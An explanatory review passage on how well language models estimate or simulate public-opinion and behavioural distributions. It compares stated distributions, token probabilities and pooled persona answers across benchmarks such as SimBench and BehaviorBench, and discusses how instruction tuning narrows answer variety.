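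Using token probabilities instead of sequences would make the gap much larger, about 140% for GPT-4. Meister and colleagues chose sequences because token probabilities performed too poorly to be a serious alternative.

For researchers who need individual answers, they recommend asking the model to state a distribution, then drawing from it with an ordinary random number generator. This works well for one question at a time, but a simulated respondent usually has to answer many, and separate distributions don't show which answers the same person tends to give together.

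### The biased coin

In a simpler test, the researchers told a model the probability that a coin lands heads and asked it to simulate a flip. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the token for heads should have a probability of 70%. The token probabilities were far from the values in the prompt. When the model wrote a sequence of 30 flips or stated the distribution, the results were much closer.

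The prompt gives the probability of heads, so a model can state the distribution correctly by copying the number. This part of the test therefore does not show that a model can work out a distribution for itself. It is also unclear whether the token probabilities really failed because, as Wagner and Abend point out, a model that takes the request as asking for a guess about the next toss should always choose the more likely side.

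The sequences are more informative, since writing 30 letters in roughly the right proportion takes more than copying a number. But GPT-4's probability of writing heads changed with the position in the sequence, when every coin flip should have had the same chance of heads.

The survey results are stronger evidence for stated distributions because no survey prompt contained the group's distribution for the question being asked. When given only a persona, the model had to rely entirely on what it had learned in training.

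### What examples add and what personas distort

The next table shows how the stated distributions depended on the prompt. Each figure is the TV averaged over the five models. The researchers did not report GlobalOpinionQA results without a named country.

| Dataset | Uniform guess | No group named | Persona | Persona and five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 0.381 | 0.414 | 0.232 | 0.203 |
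| GlobalOpinionQA | 0.486 | – | 0.330 | 0.249 |
| Books | 0.223 | 0.232 | 0.265 | 0.214 |

On OpinionQA, naming the group in the prompt made the largest difference. When the prompt did not name the group, the models did slightly worse than a uniform guess, possibly because some of the percentages described the model's own view rather than the group's.

The five examples lowered the error of every model's stated distributions on every dataset. On OpinionQA, Opus's error fell the most, from 0.238 to 0.146, while GPT-4's barely changed (0.181 to 0.179). The sequences generally improved too, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's got worse on OpinionQA. Meister and colleagues recommend including past survey data in the prompt wherever it exists.

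It is less clear how much the models contributed to this improvement. The examples come from the same group and cover similar subjects, so their distributions are informative by themselves. Averaging the five example distributions without using a model would be a natural comparison, but the paper does not include it.

For the books, however, all five models' stated distributions with a persona alone were worse than a uniform guess, and worse than the same model's distributions when the prompt named no group. Opus, for example, went from 0.210 with no group named to 0.285 with the persona. With the examples, most models were slightly better than a uniform guess, but none by more than 0.016. The human data are rough, which leaves little room for improvement, but this cannot explain why naming the group made the estimates worse.

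Stereotyping probably caused much of the damage. When the researchers pooled all the books, 33% of Democrats' real ratings were "very unlikely" and 12% were "very likely". Models with a Democratic persona gave 13% and 25% on average. They portrayed Democrats as much keener readers than real Democrats were, and as keener than Republicans. The examples greatly reduced this error, as expected, since they showed the models how often real Democrats give low ratings.

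People who guessed Democrats' ratings made the same kind of mistake, though to a lesser extent. The models may have learned the stereotype from what people write.

### How well people guess

To put the models' scores in context, Meister and colleagues asked online workers to estimate the same distributions. The workers saw a question, gave their own answer, and then estimated how a named group would divide among the options. Some also saw the five examples. The study used 246 workers for OpinionQA and 374 for the books, with four estimates per question. The researchers left out GlobalOpinionQA because they did not expect these workers to know enough about opinion in other countries.

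The human estimates had an average TV of 0.250. Four models did better with stated distributions: GPT-4 (0.204), Opus (0.219), Llama 3 70B (0.225) and Haiku (0.235). GPT-3.5-Turbo did slightly worse, at 0.259. A uniform guess averages about 0.302 on these two datasets, so the human estimates improved on it by only about a sixth and GPT-4 by about a third.

Belonging to a group helped people little, if at all, to predict its answers. With a persona prompt on OpinionQA, workers scored 0.297 for their own group and 0.322 for others, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the book questions, they did no better for their own group.

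Meister and colleagues consider these human scores a low bar. Earlier research found that people are poor judges of what supporters of the other party think, and social scientists would not accept a survey in which participants guessed other people's opinions instead of giving their own. By this argument, a model that does slightly better than the workers is still far from replacing a survey.

That seems right for any use where the percentages would replace data. It matters less when the realistic alternative is a guess, such as when a researcher drafting a questionnaire wants to know which questions will divide people. But the relevant comparison is then with someone who knows the polling on the subject, and the experiment tested only ordinary online workers.

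### The same comparison on newer models

Studies from 2026 still find that most general-purpose models describe groups better than they simulate them. On Pew's economic questions, Grief-Albert and colleagues compared stated distributions with pooled free-text answers from models playing members of a group. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct's TV, averaged over the general public and six groups, was 0.185 for stated distributions and 0.427 for pooled answers. For the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B, the figures were 0.213 and 0.458. A uniform guess scored 0.271, and Claude Opus 4.6, which was tested only on stated distributions, scored 0.142.

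The base versions of these models showed a much smaller difference. Olmo's 32B base model scored 0.223 for stated distributions and 0.274 for pooled answers, while the 7B base model did better with pooled answers (0.248) than with stated distributions (0.278). Instruction tuning may therefore account for much of the gap in the benchmark by Meister and colleagues, who tested only instruction-tuned models. However, the two tasks in the newer study were imperfectly matched. The prompts for stated distributions listed the options, while the free-text answers had to be sorted by a second model, whose sorting agreed only moderately well with a human expert's.

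*BehaviorBench* extends the comparison to newer models and to economic games, such as deciding how to divide $100 with a stranger. On a scale where 100 is the full range of possible choices, Claude Opus 5's stated distributions of players' first moves had an average Wasserstein distance of 8.9 from the real ones, compared with 26.7 for its simulated moves. GPT-5.6 Sol's figures were 6.5 and 24.9. Centaur-70B, a model trained on behavioural data, was more accurate with simulated moves (16.9) than with stated distributions (32.3).

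The game results probably exaggerate the gap for general-purpose models. The simulation prompt told the model it was a player and asked for its move, without describing any person or population. A model that repeatedly made the move it considered best would be following those instructions, even though its moves would not match the spread of human choices.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, avoided this problem by describing a real survey respondent in every prompt. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on the American General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. The models either chose one answer for the person described or gave a probability for each option, and the researchers pooled the results. They measured the distance from the real answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. On the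 General Social Survey, the divergence was 0.056 to 0.090 for single answers and 0.011 to 0.023 for stated probabilities. The improvement was also large on the World Values Survey, except for the smallest Llama model, which mostly failed to return usable probabilities.

These pooled results looked good even though the models stereotyped the groups within them. Chen and colleagues found that political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variation in the models' answers. Asking for probabilities did not remove the problem, and Sonnet 4.6 stereotyped more than the smaller Haiku 4.5. Exaggerated differences between groups can cancel out when answers are pooled, so a model may match the public as a whole while misrepresenting both liberals and conservatives.

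## Twenty datasets scored against a uniform guess

Meister and colleagues tested five models on only three sets of questions, so it was unclear whether their results would hold for other kinds of question. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, tested 45 models on 20 datasets. Its score compares each prediction with a uniform guess.

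### The datasets and the prompts

Several datasets are opinion surveys, including OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Others record how people chose between two gambling machines, resolved moral dilemmas, rated jokes, described their own personality or answered factual questions. The participants came from more than 130 countries, but the models received every question in English. Eight datasets use representative samples. Many of the others come from online workers or volunteers on a website.

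The benchmark has two parts. In the population part, models predict how all the participants in a dataset answered a question. This part contains 7,167 questions, at most 500 from any one dataset. In the group part, models predict the answers of people who share one attribute, such as an age band or a religion. It contains 6,343 cases from five large surveys, and Hu and colleagues picked its questions because groups disagree on them.

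They read token probabilities from the base models and asked the instruction-tuned models to state distributions. The prompt told a tuned model that it was a group of people with certain characteristics, then asked what percentage of the group would choose each option. To check this choice of method, they also read token probabilities from several tuned models. Stated distributions scored higher for every one, and many of the token-probability scores were far below the score of a uniform guess. This agrees with the findings of Meister and colleagues.

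The check did not include stated distributions from base models, so every comparison between base and tuned models in SimBench is also a comparison between two ways of asking. This matters for some of the conclusions below.

### How the score works

The score compares a model's error with the error of a uniform guess:

S = 100 × (1 − TV(human, model) / TV(human, uniform))

A perfect match scores 100, a uniform guess scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. In the vaccine example, where people answer 40/35/15/10, the uniform guess has a TV of 0.25. The close reply of 45/30/15/10 has a TV of 0.05 and scores 100 × (1 − 0.05/0.25) = 80. The confident reply of 90/10/0/0 has a TV of 0.50 and scores 100 × (1 − 0.50/0.25) = −100.

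This simple form doesn't work when people are evenly or almost evenly divided. If they answer 26/25/25/24, the uniform guess has a TV of only 0.01, so a very good reply with a TV of 0.05 would score −400. If they answer 25/25/25/25, the formula divides by zero. Hu and colleagues therefore replaced the denominator with the average TV of a uniform guess over the whole dataset. If that average is 0.25, the same reply scores 80.

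With this change, a uniform guess still averages 0 over each dataset, but it no longer scores 0 on every question. It scores close to 100 on questions where people are evenly divided and well below 0 where they agree.

A model also can't score 100 in practice, because some of the human distributions are estimated from few responses. The gambling dataset averages 17 responses per question. If the true split is 70/30, the split among 17 respondents will differ from it by a TV of about 0.09 on average, so a model that answered exactly 70/30 would lose points.

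### Which models did well

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest (40.80), followed by GPT-4.1 (34.55) and DeepSeek-R1 (34.52). Most of the models scored below 20. Ten scored below 0, and nine of those have 8 billion parameters or fewer.

A score of 40.80 means that the best model's error was about 40% lower than the uniform guess's. In raw terms, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an average TV of 0.191, compared with 0.348 for a uniform guess. Hu and colleagues write that the score means the model's predictions are closer to a uniform distribution than to the human answers, but the score does not measure the distance between the model and the uniform distribution. For the vaccine question, a reply of 55/35/5/5 scores 40, yet its TV is 0.15 from the human answers and 0.40 from a uniform distribution.

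Larger models generally scored higher, and each doubling in size added roughly the same number of points. The table shows the two model families with the widest range of sizes.

| Model | Base, token probabilities | Instruction-tuned, stated distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.84 | −12.04 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.75 | 6.36 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.92 | 20.75 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.27 | 23.76 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.34 | 27.61 |
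| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.12 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.21 | 16.56 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | – | 28.40 |

The growth is much clearer in the right-hand column. Among base models, Qwen improved slowly, while Llama got slightly worse between 8 and 70 billion parameters. The instruction-tuned versions were worse than the base versions at small sizes and much better at large ones. Estimating percentages and writing them out is harder than choosing a letter, and small models may be bad at it. The base models' scores may also suffer from the letter and position bias seen in the census experiment, since the description of the method doesn't mention averaging over option orders.

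The tuned Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters had practically the same score, so size is not the only thing that matters. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated strongly with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects (0.94), and much less with scores on competition mathematics (0.48). Eight models are too few to separate the two abilities with confidence, but the pattern makes sense if the task depends mostly on knowing things about people.

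More reasoning before the answer did not consistently raise scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.80 without reasoning and 39.46 with up to 4,000 tokens of it. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 27.77 at its low reasoning setting and 28.99 at its high one. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its score from 34.55 to 33.11, and the same request barely changed DeepSeek-V3's score. Hu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that deliberation makes the predictions too rational, since people often answer by rule of thumb.

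### Which questions were hard

The five best models scored highest on ordinary survey questions, with scores of up to about 60 on OpinionQA. They scored lower on gambles and moral dilemmas, where the task is to predict a choice instead of an opinion. On datasets about Machiavellian attitudes, conspiracy beliefs and the funniness of jokes, even these models often scored worse than a uniform guess.

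Hu and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models less likely to portray people with unpleasant or fringe views. This could explain the results on Machiavellianism and conspiracies, but it is less convincing for jokes, where a model has little information for predicting how visitors to a joke website will rate a particular joke. GPT-4.1's score of 61.9 on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism also goes against the explanation.

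The models were also less accurate about groups than about the population. On the same questions, naming a group lowered the five best models' scores by 1.3 to 4.6 points. The loss was largest for groups defined by how religious they are (9.9 points) and smallest for men and women (1.2 points). These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary questions, because the group part contains only questions on which groups differ strongly.

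### Agreement, disagreement and instruction tuning

The best-known finding from SimBench is about how instruction tuning changes a model's accuracy. Hu and colleagues took 13 pairs of a base model and its tuned version, sorted the questions by the normalised entropy of the human answers, and calculated the average change in score at each level.

Where people largely agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as people became more divided and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, roughly that of a 75/25 split between two options. Above that, the tuned models did worse than the base models. The vaccine question, with an entropy of 0.90, would fall in this range. The correlation between entropy and the benefit of tuning was −0.94.

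The correlation is this strong partly because the averaging removes most of the variation between questions. In a separate analysis of individual questions, entropy, dataset and model together explained only 17% of the variation in TV. Even so, as entropy rose from 0.5 to 1, the base models' TV fell by about 0.12, while the tuned models' TV rose by about 0.05.

Hu and colleagues attribute the trade-off to how developers train the two kinds of model. Training on text minimises the KL divergence KL(H ‖ M), where H is the distribution of what people write and M is the model's distribution. This divergence becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something people write, so the model learns to cover every possibility. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(M ‖ H), where H is now the distribution that the reward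 favours. A model can then ignore some possibilities with only a small increase in the divergence. Suppose H is 50/50 and the model gives 99/1. The divergence is 1.61 in the first direction and 0.64 in the second. If the model moves to 100/0, the first becomes infinite, but the second only rises to 0.69.

This argument is about the probabilities a model assigns to whole replies, and in SimBench a tuned model's reply is a full list of percentages. A model could put all its probability on the reply "40, 35, 15, 10" and still describe a divided public correctly. The theory therefore predicts that single answers will be too concentrated, but it doesn't directly predict the same for stated percentages.

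Part of the trade-off has a simpler explanation. Suppose a base model gives a uniform distribution on every question, as many base models nearly did in the census experiment after averaging over option orders. Suppose also that its tuned version has a constant TV of 0.15, and that a uniform guess has an average TV of 0.335 on the dataset, as it does in SimBench's population part.

| Human answers | Score of the uniform base model | Score of the tuned model | Change from tuning |
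|---|---|---|---|
| 85/10/3/2 | −79 | 55 | +134 |
| 28/26/24/22 | 88 | 55 | −33 |

Tuning appears to help on the question where people agree and hurt on the one where they are divided, even though the tuned model is equally accurate on both and the base model has no information about either. A base model's advantage on divided questions is therefore weak evidence that it represents the diversity of human opinion, since it may just be giving flat answers where those happen to be right.

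Flatness cannot fully explain the result, because the tuned models' own error rose with disagreement. For someone using stated distributions, this is the more important result. The tuned models were least accurate on questions where people are almost evenly divided, which is where a uniform guess is nearly exact.

### Separating better instruction-following from lower entropy

Instruction tuning could help a model understand the request but also make its answers too concentrated. Hu and colleagues tried to separate these effects with a mediation analysis, which split the effect of instruction tuning on the SimBench score into the part that works through the normalised entropy of the model's distribution and the part that doesn't.

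The analysis uses two regressions, both controlling for the entropy of the human answers, the dataset and the model family. The first estimates that tuning lowers the entropy of the model's answers by 0.11. The second estimates how the score depends on both tuning and the entropy of the model's answers. For a given tuning status, an increase in the model's entropy from 0 to 1 is associated with a score 15.60 points higher.

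| Effect of instruction tuning | Points |
|---|---|
| Through lower entropy (−0.11 × 15.60, before rounding) | −1.74 |
| Everything else | +6.46 |
| Total | +4.72 |

On average, instruction tuning improved scores, although the loss from lower entropy cancelled about a quarter of the gain from other causes. This fits the main results, in which the best models were all instruction-tuned.

However, the 6.46 points include the effect of every difference between the two kinds of model except entropy. Hu and colleagues attribute them mainly to better instruction-following, but the tuned models also had the advantage of stating their distributions. This advantage was large, since many tuned models scored far below 0 with token probabilities while the base models did reasonably well. If the researchers had read token probabilities from both kinds of model, the total effect of tuning would probably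 have been negative.

Grief-Albert and colleagues make a fairer comparison by asking both the base and tuned versions of a model for stated distributions. On their economic questions, the total variation distances for Olmo's 32B base and tuned models convert to scores of about 18 and 32 on SimBench's scale. This suggests that tuning improves stated distributions, at least in a large model.

The analysis also assumes that higher entropy has the same effect on every question. But a flatter distribution should help where people are divided and hurt where they agree, so the −1.74 probably averages positive and negative effects.

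*The Alignment Tax* (2026) supports the claim that tuning reduces variety, and it used the same method for both versions of a model. It gave 200 factual questions to the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and collected ten replies per question from each. The base model's replies fell into 9.3 clusters per question on average and the tuned model's into 3.6. Replies were clustered by shared pairs of words, so some of the lost variety is in wording rather than content. *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (2026) compared two rewards on OpinionQA. A reward based on how often each group gives each answer produced distributions 34.5% closer to the human ones than a reward for matching individual answers did. On questions left out of training, the improvement was 14.6%. The accuracy of individual answers stayed the same. These results suggest that the loss of variety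 depends on what developers reward and is not an unavoidable result of reinforcement learning.

### Models trained on human choices

SimBench also includes Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B further trained on 10.7 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur scored 8.54, compared with 1.21 for the base model and 16.56 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. It did better where people were divided and worse where they agreed, the opposite of the instruction-tuned model. Minitaur, a version of Centaur with 8 billion parameters, scored higher than Centaur, at 14.50.

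These models may be reliable only on tasks that resemble their training data. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen models of up to 14 billion parameters on the same data. All fourteen predicted the choices of new participants in familiar experiments better than the best model without this training. In experiments absent from the training data, only three did. Most of SimBench's questions are very different from laboratory psychology tasks, so Centaur's modest score is not surprising.

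### Stated and simulated distributions on other tasks

Unlike SimBench, *BehaviorBench* compares stated distributions with pooled individual answers. It uses economic games and a 50-item personality questionnaire. For the pooled answers, the model predicts one person's behaviour at a time, while for the stated distribution it answers a single question about the whole population. As the previous section described, general-purpose models' stated distributions for the first move in a game were much more accurate than their pooled predictions.

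The next table gives the Wasserstein distances for the other eight tasks. The units are points on a 0-to-100 scale for games, steps on a five-point scale for questionnaire answers, points for personality scores, and years for age.

| What the model predicts, and from what | Claude Opus 5, simulated | Claude Opus 5, stated | Centaur-70B, simulated | Centaur-70B, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next move, from earlier rounds | 11.5 | 6.3 | 11.1 | 40.4 |
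| First move, from other games | 15.4 | 7.7 | 13.9 | 38.1 |
| Questionnaire answer, from demographics | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Questionnaire answer, from earlier answers | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Questionnaire answer, from the other 49 answers | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Personality score, from demographics | 4.96 | 1.25 | 3.23 | 5.24 |
| Personality score, from four other scores | 3.65 | 1.36 | 3.83 | 4.86 |
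| Age, from personality | 3.70 | 5.90 | 5.18 | 15.73 |

Stated distributions were better for Claude Opus 5 on six of these eight tasks. The three rows about questionnaire answers suggest that this advantage disappears when the model has enough information about each person. Across those rows, the stated distributions hardly changed, but the simulated ones improved with more information. All 13 general-purpose models did better with stated distributions when given only a person's demographics, but 12 of the 13 did better with simulation when given the person's other 49 answers.

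One would expect this if a model tends to give the most likely answer for each person. When the prompts contain little information about each person, most people look alike and get the same answer, and adding more information makes the predictions differ. But the simulated version has an unfair advantage, since its prompts contain real answers from the same people whose distribution the model is meant to match. Few researchers who want to replace a survey would have those answers.

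A researcher can also use personal information without making the model choose a single answer. Chen and colleagues did this by asking for probabilities one person at a time.

Centaur did worse with stated distributions on every task. It ranked second of 20 models on simulated distributions and last of 17 on stated ones. It was trained to produce the next choice in an experiment, not to describe a population. It may also have lost some general ability during training, since it answered 38% of questions from an economics contest correctly, while the best models answered more than 95%.

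Of the four models trained on behavioural data with results for both methods, only Centaur has a consistent advantage for simulation, though *BehaviorBench* describes this advantage as a pattern among such models. The other three are two versions of Socrates, a family trained on social-science data, and OSim-8B, trained on conversations and role-play. Across these three models and all nine tasks, including the first move in a game, the stated distribution was closer in 14 of 27 cases.

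Centaur's simulated answers were good mainly because they varied almost as much as people's answers. The standard deviation of its predictions was 93% of the human value on average, compared with 53% for Claude Opus 5 and 70% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 5 was better at predicting the average answer, missing it by 0.26 human standard deviations, compared with 0.38 for Centaur. If human choices in a game had a standard deviation of 20 points, Claude's predictions would have a standard deviation of about 11 points and an average about 5 points off, while Centaur's would have a standard deviation of about 19 points and an average about 8 points off.

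Too little variation also distorts simulated experiments. Researchers often report the effect of a treatment as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. If a model gets the difference right but halves the standard deviation, d doubles. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained a model called Chiron to reproduce the averages and spreads of published experiments. On effects from studies outside its training data, Chiron's estimates of d were off by 0.22 on average, while those of leading general-purpose models were off by 1.25 to 3.90, more than the 0.8 that psychologists usually call a large effect.

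### Newer models

The models tested in SimBench date from spring 2025 or earlier, and there appear to be no scores for newer ones. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (November 2026) still gives 40.80 as the best result.

*BehaviorBench* offers an indirect comparison, because it includes GPT-4.1, one of SimBench's best models, alongside models released up to July 2026. Seven newer models had a better average rank than GPT-4.1 on stated distributions, with Claude Opus 5 in first place. For first moves in games, the distance fell from 9.7 for GPT-4.1 to 5.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For questionnaire answers, it fell only from 0.40 to 0.36, but there was less room for improvement because random variation among the human respondents alone produces a distance of about 0.26.

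Simulated answers have improved less consistently. Claude Opus 5's simulated first moves were almost as far from the human ones as GPT-4.1's (26.7 versus 27.5). GPT-4.1 had the most accurate simulated distribution of all 20 models when predicting the next move from earlier rounds.

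## Why repeated single answers come out too narrow

General-purpose models can often state a realistic distribution, but when they simulate people one at a time, their answers vary too little. In July 2026, Jang and colleagues looked for the cause with a simpler task than a survey question. They wrote a distribution into the prompt, asked for one answer drawn from it, and repeated the request in 200 separate calls. They mainly used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, at temperature 1.

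### Drawing from a distribution in the prompt

When the prompt asked for A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls. With the percentages swapped, it answered B in all 200. The percentages only changed which option GPT-4o gave every time. Another prompt asked for 1 half of the time, 5 half of the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o avoided 2, 3 and 4 as asked, but it also never gave 5.

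GPT-4o may have taken the request as asking for its best guess, as with the biased coin in the benchmark by Meister and colleagues. This could explain the 70/30 result, but it is less convincing when no answer is a better guess than the others. For example, when asked to choose evenly among the numbers 1 to 5, GPT-4o gave the same number in 94% of calls.

Clearer instructions hardly helped. The researchers tried seven other prompts, including one that told GPT-4o its past answers had been lopsided and asked it to correct this, and one that gave 20 example answers in the right proportions. Across five distributions, the average TV was 0.52 with the plain prompt and 0.43 with the best of the others. Always giving the most likely answer would score 0.54. When GPT-4o stated the distributions instead, its TV was only 0.03, but it could do this by copying the numbers from the prompt.

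The researchers then asked models for a random whole number from 1 to 100, with no other instructions about the distribution. GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls. Other models also overused certain numbers, which varied by model.

| Model | Most frequent number | Share of calls | Different numbers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
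| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |

On average, 200 random draws would contain about 87 different numbers, and the most frequent would make up about 3% of the draws. GPT-5.4 came much closer to this than the other models. On the 70/30 task, it gave its more frequent answer 77% of the time, but when the prompt asked for a 50/30/20 split, it gave the same answer in 94.5% of calls. Jang and colleagues write that the random draw "does not exist" in instruction-tuned models. That describes GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 well but is too strong for GPT-5.4.

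### Why a higher temperature does not help

Raising the temperature is the obvious way to get more varied answers. How far it would have to rise depends on the gap between the scores of the two leading options, which researchers call logits. Since a token's probability is proportional to exp(score / temperature), the ratio of the two probabilities is

P(A) / P(B) = exp(gap / T)

where T is the temperature. For a 70/30 split, this ratio must equal 0.7/0.3. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

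T = gap / ln(0.7 / 0.3) = gap / 0.847

The gap in GPT-4o's scores was 14.75, so the temperature would have to be about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. The odds in favour of A are about 2.5 million to one at temperature 1 and still about 1,600 to one at temperature 2.

The same calculation gives a different temperature for each distribution. The table shows what would put the two leading options in the right ratio.

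| Requested distribution | Share of the most frequent answer | Gap in scores | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/30/20 | 98% | 3.75 | 7 |
| 70/30 | 100% | 14.75 | 17 |
| 40/30/15/10/5 | 100% | over 16 | over 55 |
| 50% on 1 and 50% on 5 | 100% | 9.21 | none |

No temperature works in the last row because two options with different scores never become exactly equally likely. A researcher would also need to know the right distribution to choose the temperature. And because temperature affects the entire vocabulary, very high settings would often produce tokens not among the options.

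Temperature scaling worked better for Meister and colleagues because they applied it only to the recorded probabilities of the option letters and could set the temperature to any value.

Asking GPT-4o for a 70/30 split seems to have made its answers more concentrated. Without that request, the gap between A and B was 6.50, less than half as large.

### Reasoning through a draw and writing a list

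A computer program can draw from a 70/30 distribution by generating a random number between 0 and 1 and returning A if the number is below 0.7. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to follow this procedure in writing. It applied the rule correctly in all 200 calls, but every number it chose was between 0.23 and 0.65, so the answer was always A.

GPT-4o's answer matched the number it had generated in only 37.5% of calls for an even split among five options and 20% of calls for an uneven one. In the 70/30 case, however, the only problem was that the number wasn't properly random, and ordinary software can supply one that is.

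The sequence method also avoided the problem. When GPT-4o wrote 20 answers in one reply, their proportions were almost exactly right, with an average TV of 0.03. The improvement depended on having several answers in the same reply. When each list had only one answer, the answers were as concentrated as before, but with lists of five, the TV was 0.20 or less on every task the researchers tried.

GPT-4o wrote the answers in these lists in almost the same order each time, and for a fair coin it mostly alternated heads and tails, so the lists were not random draws. It appears to fill a quota for each option. This can make the total more accurate than 20 random draws would be, but the individual answers cannot be treated as coming from independent respondents.

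### How training after the base model narrows the answers

To find the source of the problem, Jang and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five distributions: an even split among five options, a fair coin, 70/30, 40/10/0/10/40 and 50/20/10/10/10. Instruction tuning raised the average TV from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B.

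Researchers could study OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in more detail because its developers released a version from each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example replies. Preference optimisation then trains it on pairs of better and worse replies. In the final stage, reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check.

| Model | Average TV |
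|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | 0.236 |
| OLMo-2, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| OLMo-2, after preference optimisation | 0.411 |
| OLMo-2, after reinforcement learning | 0.442 |
| Qwen2.5, base | 0.203 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, base model with further text training | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 0.540 |

The error grew at every stage, but more training does not by itself cause the problem. The control, Qwen2.5-Coder, is the base model trained on trillions more tokens of ordinary text and code, and its answers are no less accurate.

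One weakness of the comparison is that the base models' prompts contained three worked examples and the tuned models' prompts did not. A further experiment used the same prompt throughout. The researchers subtracted a base model's parameters from those of its tuned version and added varying amounts of the difference back to the base model. Answers became more concentrated as they added more of it. For Qwen2.5, the average TV was 0.198 with none of the difference, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it. For OLMo-2 and its version after supervised fine-tuning, the figures were 0.236, 0.317 and 0.410.

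Reinforcement learning alone does not easily explain these results. Hu and colleagues' KL-divergence argument does not cover supervised fine-tuning, which minimises the divergence in the same direction as the original training on text. Yet supervised fine-tuning accounts for about 40% of OLMo-2's total increase. Mistral's answers also narrowed, and its developers describe a tuning process based on supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning from human feedback. Supervised fine-tuning may narrow answers because its example replies usually show one good answer to each request, not the range of answers people would give.

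The experiments provide weaker evidence on whether base models can sample accurately. Picking an option uniformly at random, regardless of the prompt, would score about 0.20 on these five distributions, roughly the same as the base models. On the 70/30 task, the base models' TV was 0.03 to 0.15, better than the 0.20 for a uniform choice, so they made some use of the percentages. But much of their advantage over tuned models may come from spreading answers almost evenly across the options, as in the census experiment.

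Jang and colleagues acknowledge that all the base models failed on the two uneven five-option distributions. They also note that they compared base and tuned versions only at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Because OLMo-2's training stages build on one another, they add, its figures don't show the separate effect of each kind of training.

### From coins to survey questions

A simulated survey may not need varied answers from each persona, as long as different personas disagree in realistic proportions. Jang and colleagues tested this on 100 OpinionQA questions with five-point answer scales. They had GPT-4o answer every question once as each of 100 personas and pooled the answers. They also asked GPT-4o to state the public's response distribution in a single call without a persona.

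The pooled answers had an average TV distance of 0.46 from Pew's results, compared with 0.22 for the stated distributions. Using different personas did not make up for how little each persona's answers varied. For 80 of 100 persona-question pairs, repeated calls produced the same answer more than 90% of the time.

The paper does not report the error of a uniform guess on these questions. In the benchmark by Meister and colleagues, which used a different selection of OpinionQA questions, a uniform guess had an error of 0.381. This suggests that the pooled answers were worse than a uniform guess and the stated distributions were better.

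The personas might have been a poor match for the people who answered a particular question, so the researchers based the personas for each question on 100 people who had answered it. This closer demographic match did not improve the result. The TV was 0.484, slightly worse than before, though the difference was not statistically significant. More detailed personas might still help, since *BehaviorBench* found that simulated questionnaire answers improved when the prompt included a person's other answers.

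GPT-4o's stated distributions were also more accurate than its pooled answers on the 25 questions where the stated distributions were least accurate, with a TV of 0.339 compared with 0.494. Choosing the questions this way puts the stated distributions at a disadvantage, so the result suggests that they do better even when the model doesn't know public opinion well.

### Varying the order and wording

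Some simulations need an answer from each person, for example because the simulated people later talk to one another. For these, Jang and colleagues propose randomly varying the prompt between calls. They use four orders of the answer options, three wordings of the question and three ways of placing the persona in the prompt, giving 36 combinations. They call the method Prompt-Perturbed Argyle, after Lisa Argyle, whose 2023 work with colleagues introduced the use of personas as survey respondents. It requires no more calls than the standard method.

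| Model | Stated distribution | Simulated personas | Personas with varied prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.240 | 0.465 | 0.304 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.241 | 0.525 | 0.345 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.293 | 0.436 | 0.276 |

All four models improved, but only Llama's simulated answers became as accurate as its stated distributions. On a subset of 13 questions, changing only the order produced 60% of GPT-4o's improvement, changing only the wording produced 56%, and changing both produced 99%. Placing the persona differently added almost nothing. Changes to spacing, punctuation and the prompt's opening words produced 13% of the improvement, and raising the temperature to 1.5 produced about 15%.

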